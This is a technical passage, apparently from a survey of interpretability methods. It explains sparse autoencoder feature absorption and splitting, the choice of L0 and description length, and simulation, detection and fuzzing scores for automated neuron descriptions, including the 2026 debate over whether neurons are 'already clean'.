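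Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and proved that the L1 penalty rewards it. Let δ be the share of the general feature's direction that the specific latent takes over, from 0 for the true dictionary to 1 for full absorption. If both features have strength 1, the average sum of latent activations is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is how often both features are active and p₁₀ is how often the general one is active alone. In the example this falls steadily from 0.20 to 0.15 as δ rises, while reconstruction stays perfect, so gradient descent moves towards absorption even though L0 changes only at the end. The proof does not fix the length of the SAE's directions. If they all have length 1, the absorbed latent needs an activation of √2, and the sum is about 0.171, which is still below 0.20.

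Designs without an L1 penalty have the same problem. *C²R* shows that TopK also favours absorption, because a latent saved on one part of an activation can be used to reconstruct another part. Chanin and colleagues observed this in a toy experiment with BatchTopK.

Another of their toy experiments used four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, absorption appeared in that pair, but the other two latents were still correct. Absorption didn't require perfect nesting, since the general latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present, even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

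To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues studied which latents represent a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. For reference, they used a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, trained on the model's activations to recognise each letter. One SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most S-words in a sample prompt but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead.

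That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large as the main latent's, so it contributed roughly as much in the probe's direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the probe's direction was first removed from the latent. The specific latent was therefore carrying the general feature, and the subject model was using it.

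To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the SAE's main latents for the letter are active. They count a word as a case of absorption if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and is at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

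All the SAEs they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since the measure excludes cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the general feature. The measure also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure to cover partial absorption and all layers, and again found more absorption in larger dictionaries and less at higher L0.

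A design that resists absorption may look worse on a reconstruction–sparsity curve. In the example above, an SAE that kept the general latent active on "short" would have an L0 of 0.20 and be dominated by the SAE with absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation, fit this pattern. They had the best absorption scores in Karvonen and colleagues' tests but reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with similar L0s.

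### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a single latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on the one latent that best predicted a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

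Splitting is less worrying than absorption, because a reader can still recognise the parts. Two latents for upper and lower case might even be more useful than one. But aiming for low L0 can favour splits that add nothing. If features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens and overlap on 1%, two latents give an L0 of 0.20. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when A and B are both active reduces L0 to 0.19. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this lowers L0 whenever the two features overlap, whether or not the combination is meaningful.

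Cao and colleagues found that a latent can be active whenever a narrower one is without being a general version of it. A latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a test that checked only for this overlap identified it as the general version of a latent for those two words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to align with the direction of the narrower concept.

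### Choosing L0

Absorption occurs even when an SAE can use as many latents as there are active features. Another problem arises when it has to use fewer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that most SAEs in use have this restriction.

Suppose feature B is active on 60% of the tokens that contain feature A, and the SAE may use only its latent for A. If that latent's direction is A, with strength 1, the SAE misses B on 60% of these tokens, and the average squared error is 0.60. If the direction is A + 0.6B, the error is 0.4² on 60% of the tokens and 0.6² on the other 40%, averaging 0.24. The SAE therefore reduces its error by including some of B in the latent for A. When two features rarely occur together, the same pressure to reduce error adds a negative amount of one to the latent for the other.

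Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the effect with artificial activations made from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true directions exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed up others, and in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with an L0 of 5 still had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary limited to the same number of active latents (4.88).

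This is a serious problem for reconstruction–sparsity curves, because below the true L0 an incorrect dictionary can reconstruct better than the correct one at the same sparsity. Researchers comparing training methods at low L0 would therefore reject one that always produced the true features. Better optimisation would not help. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and training moved it away from the correct directions.

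Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but one proposed indirect sign of it is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the SAE's directions. Latents that mix some of the same features should have directions that are less close to perpendicular, which raises this average. In the artificial data, where the true L0 is known, the average was lowest at that L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that could use only a few latents to detect labelled concepts also performed best near that L0. Many publicly available SAEs, even for large models, have an L0 below 100.

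The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular target. For one of the Gemma layers, the similarity measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. Lower values did better on other measures. In the first-letter experiments, the best single latents scored the highest average F1 at L0s of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best value also varied by letter, and rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that lower L0 often improves automated interpretability scores but worsens absorption, and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

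There may be no single correct L0 for a whole SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This may be why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

### Description length

L0 ignores the size of the dictionary, although picking one latent out of a million takes more information than picking one out of a thousand. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting this information as well. Imagine sending an SAE's output to someone who already has its decoder. For each active latent, the message must say which latent it is and how strongly it is active. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each value, the description length per token is at most about

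L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct equally well. The first uses 50 latents per token from a dictionary of 16,384 (2¹⁴), and the second uses 40 from a dictionary of about a million (2²⁰). Each active latent takes 8 bits for its value, plus 14 bits to identify it in the first dictionary or 20 in the second. Describing a token therefore takes 50 × (8 + 14) = 1,100 bits with the first SAE and 40 × (8 + 20) = 1,120 bits with the second, so the second has a longer description despite its lower L0.

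The measure also penalises the extreme case of one latent per activation. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, at the same precision, would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but it would take about 1,999 bits to identify the latent and 7 more to give its value, or about 2,006 in total. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 for this case because they multiply the two numbers instead of adding them. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, which explains 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

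To choose between SAEs, they set a maximum reconstruction error, train SAEs of different widths and L0s that meet it, and select the one with the shortest description. They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The sparsest, widest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest had latents that looked like small fragments of digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. This is encouraging, but it relies on the researchers' judgement that strokes are the right parts, and digit images are much simpler than a language model's activations.

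Description length gives mixed results on splitting and absorption. Knowing how often each latent is active allows a more efficient code, whose length equals the entropy of the latents. In the splitting example, where A and B overlap on 1% of tokens, two latents take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954, so the pointless third latent is no longer an improvement. If the overlap were 5%, three latents would take 0.859 bits and be the better choice.

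In the absorption example, however, the true dictionary takes 0.896 bits and the absorbed one 0.755, so minimising description length still selects the wrong dictionary. If the code is hierarchical and encodes the specific feature only when the general one is active, the true dictionary takes 0.748 bits, slightly less than the absorbed one. The true dictionary's L0 is still 0.20. Minimising description length can therefore select the true features only if the SAE's structure matches the hierarchy.

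When SAEs have equal reconstruction error, researchers can use description length to weigh a larger dictionary against a lower L0. They still have to choose the acceptable error, the precision of the values and the type of code, and to assume that the shortest description uses the same parts as the subject model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that description length cannot determine the best L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because changing L0 also changes the reconstruction error, and description lengths are comparable only when that error is equal.

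## Scoring a description by simulating activations

A dictionary can be sparse and accurate even if nobody can say what its latents respond to. Description scores are meant to detect this, and the oldest automated one is the simulation score. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced it for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The procedure works for any unit that has one value per token, including an SAE's latents.

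### Writing the description

The researchers first run the subject model over a large collection of 64-token excerpts and record the unit's value on every token. They then pick the excerpts with the highest values, give some of these to the explainer, and keep others for scoring.

The explainer receives each token next to a whole number from 0 to 10. To get these numbers, the researchers set negative values to zero, rescale the rest so that the unit's largest value becomes 10, and round the results. If the largest value is 4.0, a value of 1.3 becomes 3. The explainer then writes a phrase that fits the pattern, such as "words for days of the week".

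Excerpts with high activations are the obvious choice, because a unit that responds to something rare is almost always at zero in ordinary text. But they only show what the unit does when it is most active. If a unit responds strongly to French recipes and half as strongly to German tax law, its top excerpts may all be recipes, and the explainer has no evidence that the unit also responds to tax law.

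### Simulating the unit

The scorer receives the description and a new excerpt, without the true values, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The scorer is a language model, so it assigns a probability to each of the eleven numbers. Bills and colleagues use all of them, by taking the expected value:

sₜ = 0 × Pₜ(0) + 1 × Pₜ(1) + … + 10 × Pₜ(10)

Here Pₜ(k) is the probability that the scorer assigns to the number k at token t. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to 0, 0.1 to 5 and 0.3 to 8. The most likely number is 0, but the expected value is 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9. The expected value reflects the substantial probability that the scorer assigned to a strong activation. Using the most likely number instead would give this token the same simulated activation as one where the scorer assigned 0 a probability of 1.

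Running the scorer separately for every token would be slow, so Bills and colleagues put the word "unknown" wherever a number should go and read the probabilities at all those positions in a single pass. This shortcut requires access to the scorer's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. Even with the shortcut, OpenAI called the whole procedure "quite compute intensive", and later researchers often replaced it with yes-or-no tests that need less compute.

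### The correlation

If aₜ is the true value at token t, and ā and s̄ are the averages of the true and predicted values, the simulation score is

ρ = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

with each sum running over all the scored tokens. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the truth, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

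Suppose a text has five tokens:

| Token | True value | Prediction | True minus mean (2) | Prediction minus mean (1.8) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |

The products add up to 30. The squared differences from the mean add up to 48 for the true values and 28.8 for the predictions, so the score is 30/√(48 × 28.8), or about 0.81.

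Correlation doesn't depend on scale. If every prediction were ten times smaller, the score would still be 0.81, but the squared error would rise from 17 to about 59, which is worse than guessing the mean every time. Ignoring scale is reasonable here because a description like "words for days of the week" contains no information about the scale of the neuron's activations, and the scorer's range of 0 to 10 is arbitrary. The square of the score, here about 0.65, is the share of the variance that the predictions would explain after the best possible rescaling.

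The strongest activations heavily influence the score. In the example, the scorer got the third token nearly right, wrongly predicted activity on the fourth and missed the weak activation on the fifth. Without the third token, the score would be −0.33. A description can therefore score 0.81 by predicting the peaks correctly, even if it is useless for all other activations.

### Which text to score on

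Random text is impractical for scoring sparse units, though it seems the fairest choice. A latent active on one token in 10,000 has about a 97% chance of being inactive throughout five random excerpts of 64 tokens each. All the true values are then zero, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

Using only excerpts with high values also allows an overly broad description to score as well as the correct one. For example, a latent might be active only on the word "Monday", and its five top excerpts might each contain that word once and mention no other day. The description "days of the week" then scores a perfect 1 on these 320 tokens, the same as the correct description. If five random excerpts are added in which other days appear five times, the scorer using the broad description predicts activity on ten of the 640 tokens and is right about five of them. If all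 these activations have equal strength, the broad description's score falls to 0.70, while the correct description still scores 1.

The usual compromise is therefore to combine held-out top excerpts with random ones. Bills and colleagues called the result the top-and-random score, and they also computed a random-only score. A sparse unit is active far more often in the combined sample than in normal text, so the top-and-random score does not estimate how well the description would work on a typical page.

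### The results for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Bills and colleagues produced a description and a score for every one of them, and most of the scores were poor. The highest ones were distributed as follows:

| Score | Neurons, top-and-random | Neurons, random-only |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 5,203 (1.7%) | 732 (0.2%) |
| Above 0.9 | 189 (0.06%) | 86 (0.03%) |

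A score of 0.7 means the predictions could account for about half of the variance. Seven times as many neurons reach this score when the sample includes top excerpts as when it does not, which suggests that many descriptions fit a neuron's peak activity but not its ordinary activity. A high score also did not show that a neuron was important. OpenAI reported that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many interesting ones.

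Descriptions that people wrote from the same kind of evidence scored better than GPT-4's. When contractors compared descriptions of the same neuron, they tended to prefer the one with the higher score, and did so more consistently when the difference in scores was large. This is some evidence that the score matches people's judgment of a good description, though mainly for large differences.

Bills and colleagues found that more capable explainers scored higher on average, and that revising the descriptions also raised scores. To revise a description, GPT-4 proposed text that might be a counterexample, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on that text, and GPT-4 rewrote the description using the true activations. This helps because top excerpts alone may not show that a description is too broad. "Days of the week" fits the top excerpts for the Monday latent, for example, but testing it on "Tuesday"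 reveals the error. Even with both changes, GPT-4 could not describe most neurons well.

Changing the units being described had a larger effect. In one experiment on a layer of GPT-2 small, Bills and colleagues started with random directions in the space of neuron activations. GPT-4 described each direction, and they adjusted the direction to fit the description better, then repeated both steps. The average score rose from about 0.06 for the random directions to about 0.7, compared with about 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the adjusted directions, because the process was designed to raise their scores. Still, it showed that the layer contained directions that GPT-4 could describe much better than the neurons. A few months later, researchers began to report the same of SAE features.

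### SAE latents against neurons

Cunningham and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to compare SAE latents with other decompositions of Pythia-70M. GPT-4 wrote each description from five top excerpts. GPT-3.5 then simulated the latent on five other top excerpts and five random ones, chosen so that the latent's value varied within them. For the first five latents of an SAE on the residual stream after an early layer, the results were:

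| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

These average about 0.31, and none of the five reaches 0.7. In the early layers, the SAE's latents still scored clearly higher on average than random directions, the original coordinates, and the directions from principal or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers.

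The original coordinates of the residual stream are a weak baseline because they have no special status in the subject model. Bricken and colleagues compared latents with MLP neurons, a stronger baseline, in a small one-layer model. A researcher who did not know which units were which rated them on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median latent scored 12. Bricken and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude describe the units and predict their values, and the latents again scored higher. The examples covered the whole range of each unit's activity, so the result did not depend only on the peaks.

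Some of the advantage may come from sparsity itself. A neuron in an ordinary model has a small non-zero value on many tokens. An SAE sets nearly all such values to zero, which leaves less for a description to predict. Suppose a unit has a value of 10 on 5 tokens out of 640, all of them the name of one politician, and a value of 3 on another 100 tokens loosely connected to him. If the scorer predicts 10 on the name and 0 everywhere else, the score is 0.61. If a threshold then removes the weak values, the same predictions score 1, even though the description and the peaks haven't changed.

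The SAE's advantage is still real, because weak values can affect the subject model, and removing them without much loss in reconstruction is an achievement. But to test whether SAE training finds better directions, researchers should also score the neurons with their weak values removed. OpenAI found higher neuron scores in models trained with different activation functions, so these scores depend partly on the design of the subject model.

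### What a low score means

A low score has several possible causes, which the number alone does not distinguish. Consider again a sample of 640 tokens in which all activations have the same strength:

- A unit responds to two unrelated things, five times each, and the description covers only one of them. The scorer finds 5 of the 10 active tokens.
- A unit responds to one thing, five times, and the description is too broad. The scorer finds all five active tokens and wrongly predicts five more.
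- A unit responds to one thing, ten times, and the description is correct, but the scorer recognises only 5 of the 10 cases.

The score is 0.70 in all three cases, but only the first counts against the decomposition, because the problem there is with the unit. In the second case the problem is with the explainer, and in the third it is with the scorer.

Cunningham and colleagues raised this problem when they discussed the lower scores in later layers. They suggested that SAEs might work less well there, but that the latents might also be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. They also noted that language models sometimes missed patterns that depended on the next or previous token instead of the current one. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital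 letter or help the model count sentences, but a description of the input would be the same in both cases. OpenAI also warned that a unit might represent a concept that people have no word for.

One way to separate the causes of a low score is to change one part of the procedure while keeping the others fixed. The old description was part of the problem if a better explainer raises the score, and the old scorer was part of the problem if a better scorer raises the score for the same description. Bills and colleagues also built "neuron puzzles", artificial units whose correct descriptions they already knew, so any failure to find those descriptions had to come from the explainer.

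Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, trained language models for these roles. Its method samples varied candidate descriptions for each neuron and chooses the best with a fine-tuned scorer that stands in for human judgement. It then trains an explainer on the chosen descriptions, a technique called distillation, so that the explainer can write good descriptions without the compute-intensive search. When such a system describes a neuron that GPT-4 could not, the neuron's earlier score was a poor measure of whether it could be understood.

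Choosing the candidate with the highest score biases that score upward. Suppose twenty descriptions are equally good, and the choice of excerpts causes their scores to vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the twenty scores will be about 0.09 above their true level on average, so the researcher has to score the chosen description again on new excerpts. An explainer trained against one scorer may also learn wording that scores well with that scorer but means less to a human reader. A different scorer, or a person, can check for this.

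Neurons with several meanings need a different approach. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats a neuron's top excerpts as a mixture of groups, each caused by a different concept, and aims to describe each group separately. This largely solves the problem in the first case above, because a complete list of descriptions could score close to 1. A high simulation score therefore does not prove that a unit has a single meaning. The description "academic citations or Korean text" might predict a neuron's values very well, so the reader still has to decide whether a description names one thing.

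### The claim that most neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, argued that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from low scores. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he called a working hypothesis. He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with the 1.7% of neurons that his team could interpret in 2023 by its most generous measure.

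A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. In many recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The audit counts the two signs separately, so a neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated has two clean poles, even though the neuron as a whole is not clean. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

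Cammarata thinks a neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of things starts with one pattern during training and grows into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the last step looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the earlier ones. He gives a similar account of the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which both have a V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann.

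He attributes other apparent mixtures to weak tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs, but on inspection it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The tool had missed this because it used only the text before each token. Cunningham and colleagues had noticed the same limitation in automated descriptions, which supports the general point that a low score may result from a flaw in the explainer.

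The audit's result is harder to interpret because it is a judgement about how many jobs a pole has. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing. When he considers only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the neurons he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that the samples are small. He included the percentages because early reviewers wanted a number, and he advises readers to treat them as a rough guide.

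The jump from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a like-for-like comparison:

| | 2023 study | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Pole of a neuron |
| Criterion | Simulation score above 0.7 | One main job |
| Activity considered | All values in top and random excerpts | Depends on a threshold for weak activations |

The difference in criterion matters most. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him. The audit can still count such a neuron as having one main job. In a simulation, a scorer given the description "Donald Trump" would probably predict low values for many of these weak activations, which would lower the score. The invented politician neuron above, with its 100 weak activations, would have one main job by the 2026 criterion but fail the 2023 criterion with a score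 of 0.61.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has also gone back to the old model, GPT-2 XL, and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. Most of the jump therefore remains when the subject model is the same, so it must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both. One could separate these by simulating the same 500 neurons with the new descriptions and counting how many score above 0.7.

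Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about what should count as one meaning. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying that monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question" and that it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

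Searching for a theme after seeing the examples is risky because a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two things. The V-shape account of the Inception neuron is convincing to the extent that it predicts new cases, such as pool tables, and correctly excludes others. Similarly, the claim that a neuron in a language model has one function is much stronger if someone who knows only the description of that function can predict when the neuron will be active.

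### Testing the new descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper, reported tests of this kind. Research agents, which are language models that can run experiments, wrote descriptions of neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A separate judge model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This contrast is easy, as the Monday latent illustrates, because random passages seldom contain anything like the subject a neuron responds to. A description that is much too broad can therefore still score well.

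The simulation test by Tigges and colleagues is more informative, and it differs from the 2023 score. They ablate the neuron and measure the damage to the subject model, then put the simulated values in its place and measure how much of the damage this undoes. The score is that amount as a share of the most that could be undone. If ablation does 10 units of damage and at most 8 can be undone, simulated values that undo 6 would score 75%. The reported score is 73% for the ranges in which neurons are highly active.

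Unlike a correlation, this measure takes scale into account, because simulated values ten times too small would restore little of the damage. It also gives more weight to the tokens on which the neuron matters to the subject model. But no formula converts 73% of restorable damage into a correlation, so the figure doesn't show how many of these neurons would have passed the 2023 threshold. The restriction to high activity also leaves out the weak values that lower a simulation score.

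Tigges and colleagues defend the restriction on the grounds that weak activations hardly matter. Their subject model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single function or one that accounts for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect, though they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

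The sparsity result is for one model, and larger models may need more neurons per token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more. Someone explaining what happens on one token would therefore have about twenty times as many descriptions to read.

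According to the same post, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and left another, always-on expert untouched. That is more than the 20 to 200 active latents that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for testing SAEs, although the two figures come from different models and allow different losses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for neurons, finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing which units cause a particular behaviour.

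These results make neurons a stronger baseline for SAEs than they seemed in 2023. The early comparisons used small subject models and the explainers available then, and scored each neuron on all its activity, including weak values that an SAE would have set to zero. To show that an SAE's latents are easier to describe than neurons in a current model, a researcher would need to use the same explainer, scorer and excerpts for both, and exclude weak activity to the same extent.

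## Scoring a description by classifying held-out examples

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a value for every token. In a July 2024 post, the non-profit research group EleutherAI reported that simulating a latent on five passages took about 24,000 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, while asking only whether each passage activated the latent took about 780 tokens of input and 12 of output.

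Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for describing latents and scoring the descriptions, can test how well a description separates passages that activate a latent from passages that don't. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) define four tests that use a description as a classifier in this way in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. (They also propose intervention scoring, which concerns a latent's effect on the model's output.) They argue that exact activation values add little when a latent is sparse. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, with a value of 4 or 6 equally often. Predicting 5 whenever it is active and 0 otherwise would explain about 96% of its variance.

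### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives a description and five passages of 32 tokens each, in random order. It returns a 1 for each passage it expects to activate the latent on at least one token and a 0 for the others. Paulo and colleagues typically test each description on 100 active and 100 inactive passages and report the accuracy.

When the two groups differ in size, plain accuracy can be misleading. EleutherAI's 2024 version of detection used 50 active and 20 inactive passages per latent. A scorer that labeled every passage active would be right on 71% of them without using the description. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two groups, which would be 0.5 for this scorer. When the groups are the same size, such as 100 passages each, the two measures are equal.

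Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens. The scorer receives passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the 2024 version, all 70 passages activated the latent, so the scorer could not rely on a passage's topic to answer. The active tokens were marked in 50 passages, and randomly chosen inactive tokens were marked in the other 20. When EleutherAI inspected individual latents, it found that the scorer, Llama 3 70B, did badly on the wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

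A description can score well on one of these tests and badly on the other. One latent was described as responding to verbs that link a subject to more information, such as "is". This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs. But such verbs are very common, so the scorer couldn't tell which passages would activate the latent, and the detection score was only 0.43.

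As a baseline, Paulo and colleagues also scored latents with descriptions chosen at random. The median score was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, close to chance. In one experiment on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the real descriptions had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

### Surprisal and embedding scoring

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer a question. It measures how much a description helps a language model predict the text of a passage, compared with the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences":

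information value = log p(passage | description) − log p(passage | stock phrase)

A good description should have a higher information value on active passages than on inactive ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active passage has a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. If three active passages have values of 5, 3 and 1, and two inactive ones have 2 and 0, the active passage has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance.

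Embedding scoring also uses the AUROC, but ranks the passages by their similarity to the description. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. Paulo and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of the description and each passage. Their embedding model has 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not give significantly better scores.

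The method works poorly when a latent responds to a word that has little to do with the subject of the passage. One latent was active on words such as "plus", which occurred in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and a comic book. Its description had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43.

### Cost and agreement

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each latent on 100 passages. They also used Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, to compare how the tests ranked 800 descriptions.

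| Test | What the scorer judges | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | Value on each token | $18,700 | n/a |
| Simulation, single pass | Value on each token | $3,600 | n/a |
| Fuzzing | Marked tokens | $676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | Whole passage | $588 | 0.44 |
| Embedding | Similarity to the description | about $50 | 0.28 |
| Surprisal | Predictability of the passage | not reported | 0.15 |

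The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, except for embedding scoring. They understate the difference, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores than Llama but similar fuzzing and detection scores. Good simulations may therefore require the more expensive model. The single-pass shortcut is not available with Claude, and simulating token by token would cost about $219,000.

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on identifying the active tokens. The two scores can still differ, as with a description about web links with query parameters that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily detect whether the markers were on a link, but could not predict which parts of the link would activate the latent.

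Low agreement with simulation matters less if a test agrees with people. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages, on a four-point scale. Correlations with these ratings were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. With only 81 descriptions, fuzzing's lead over simulation could be due to chance, but fuzzing takes less compute and was not clearly worse. The weak correlations for surprisal and embedding suggest that they are suited only to a rough first pass.

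### Strong and weak activations

The choice of active passages affects all of these scores. Paulo and colleagues sort a latent's active passages by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, and draw ten test passages from each. The test set therefore includes weak activations, which are usually harder to describe.

Descriptions written only from the passages that activated a feature most strongly were better at rejecting inactive text but missed more of the weakly active passages. One such description, about buffers in the sense of things that separate or protect, scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description of the same feature written from the whole range of activations also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. A test using only the strongest activations could easily have missed the difference.

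Sampling from the whole range of activations can also make a pattern harder for the explainer to find. For one latent that responded to food, and often leftovers, the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. The description written from the passages that activated the latent most strongly scored 0.89. On average, though, descriptions written from the whole range scored higher.

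### The SAEBench protocol

Karvonen and colleagues use a version of detection in SAEBench:

- **Latents:** 1,000 per SAE, excluding dead ones.
- **Text:** 2 million tokens from the Pile, in sequences of 128 tokens.
- **Explainer and scorer:** GPT-4o mini for both.
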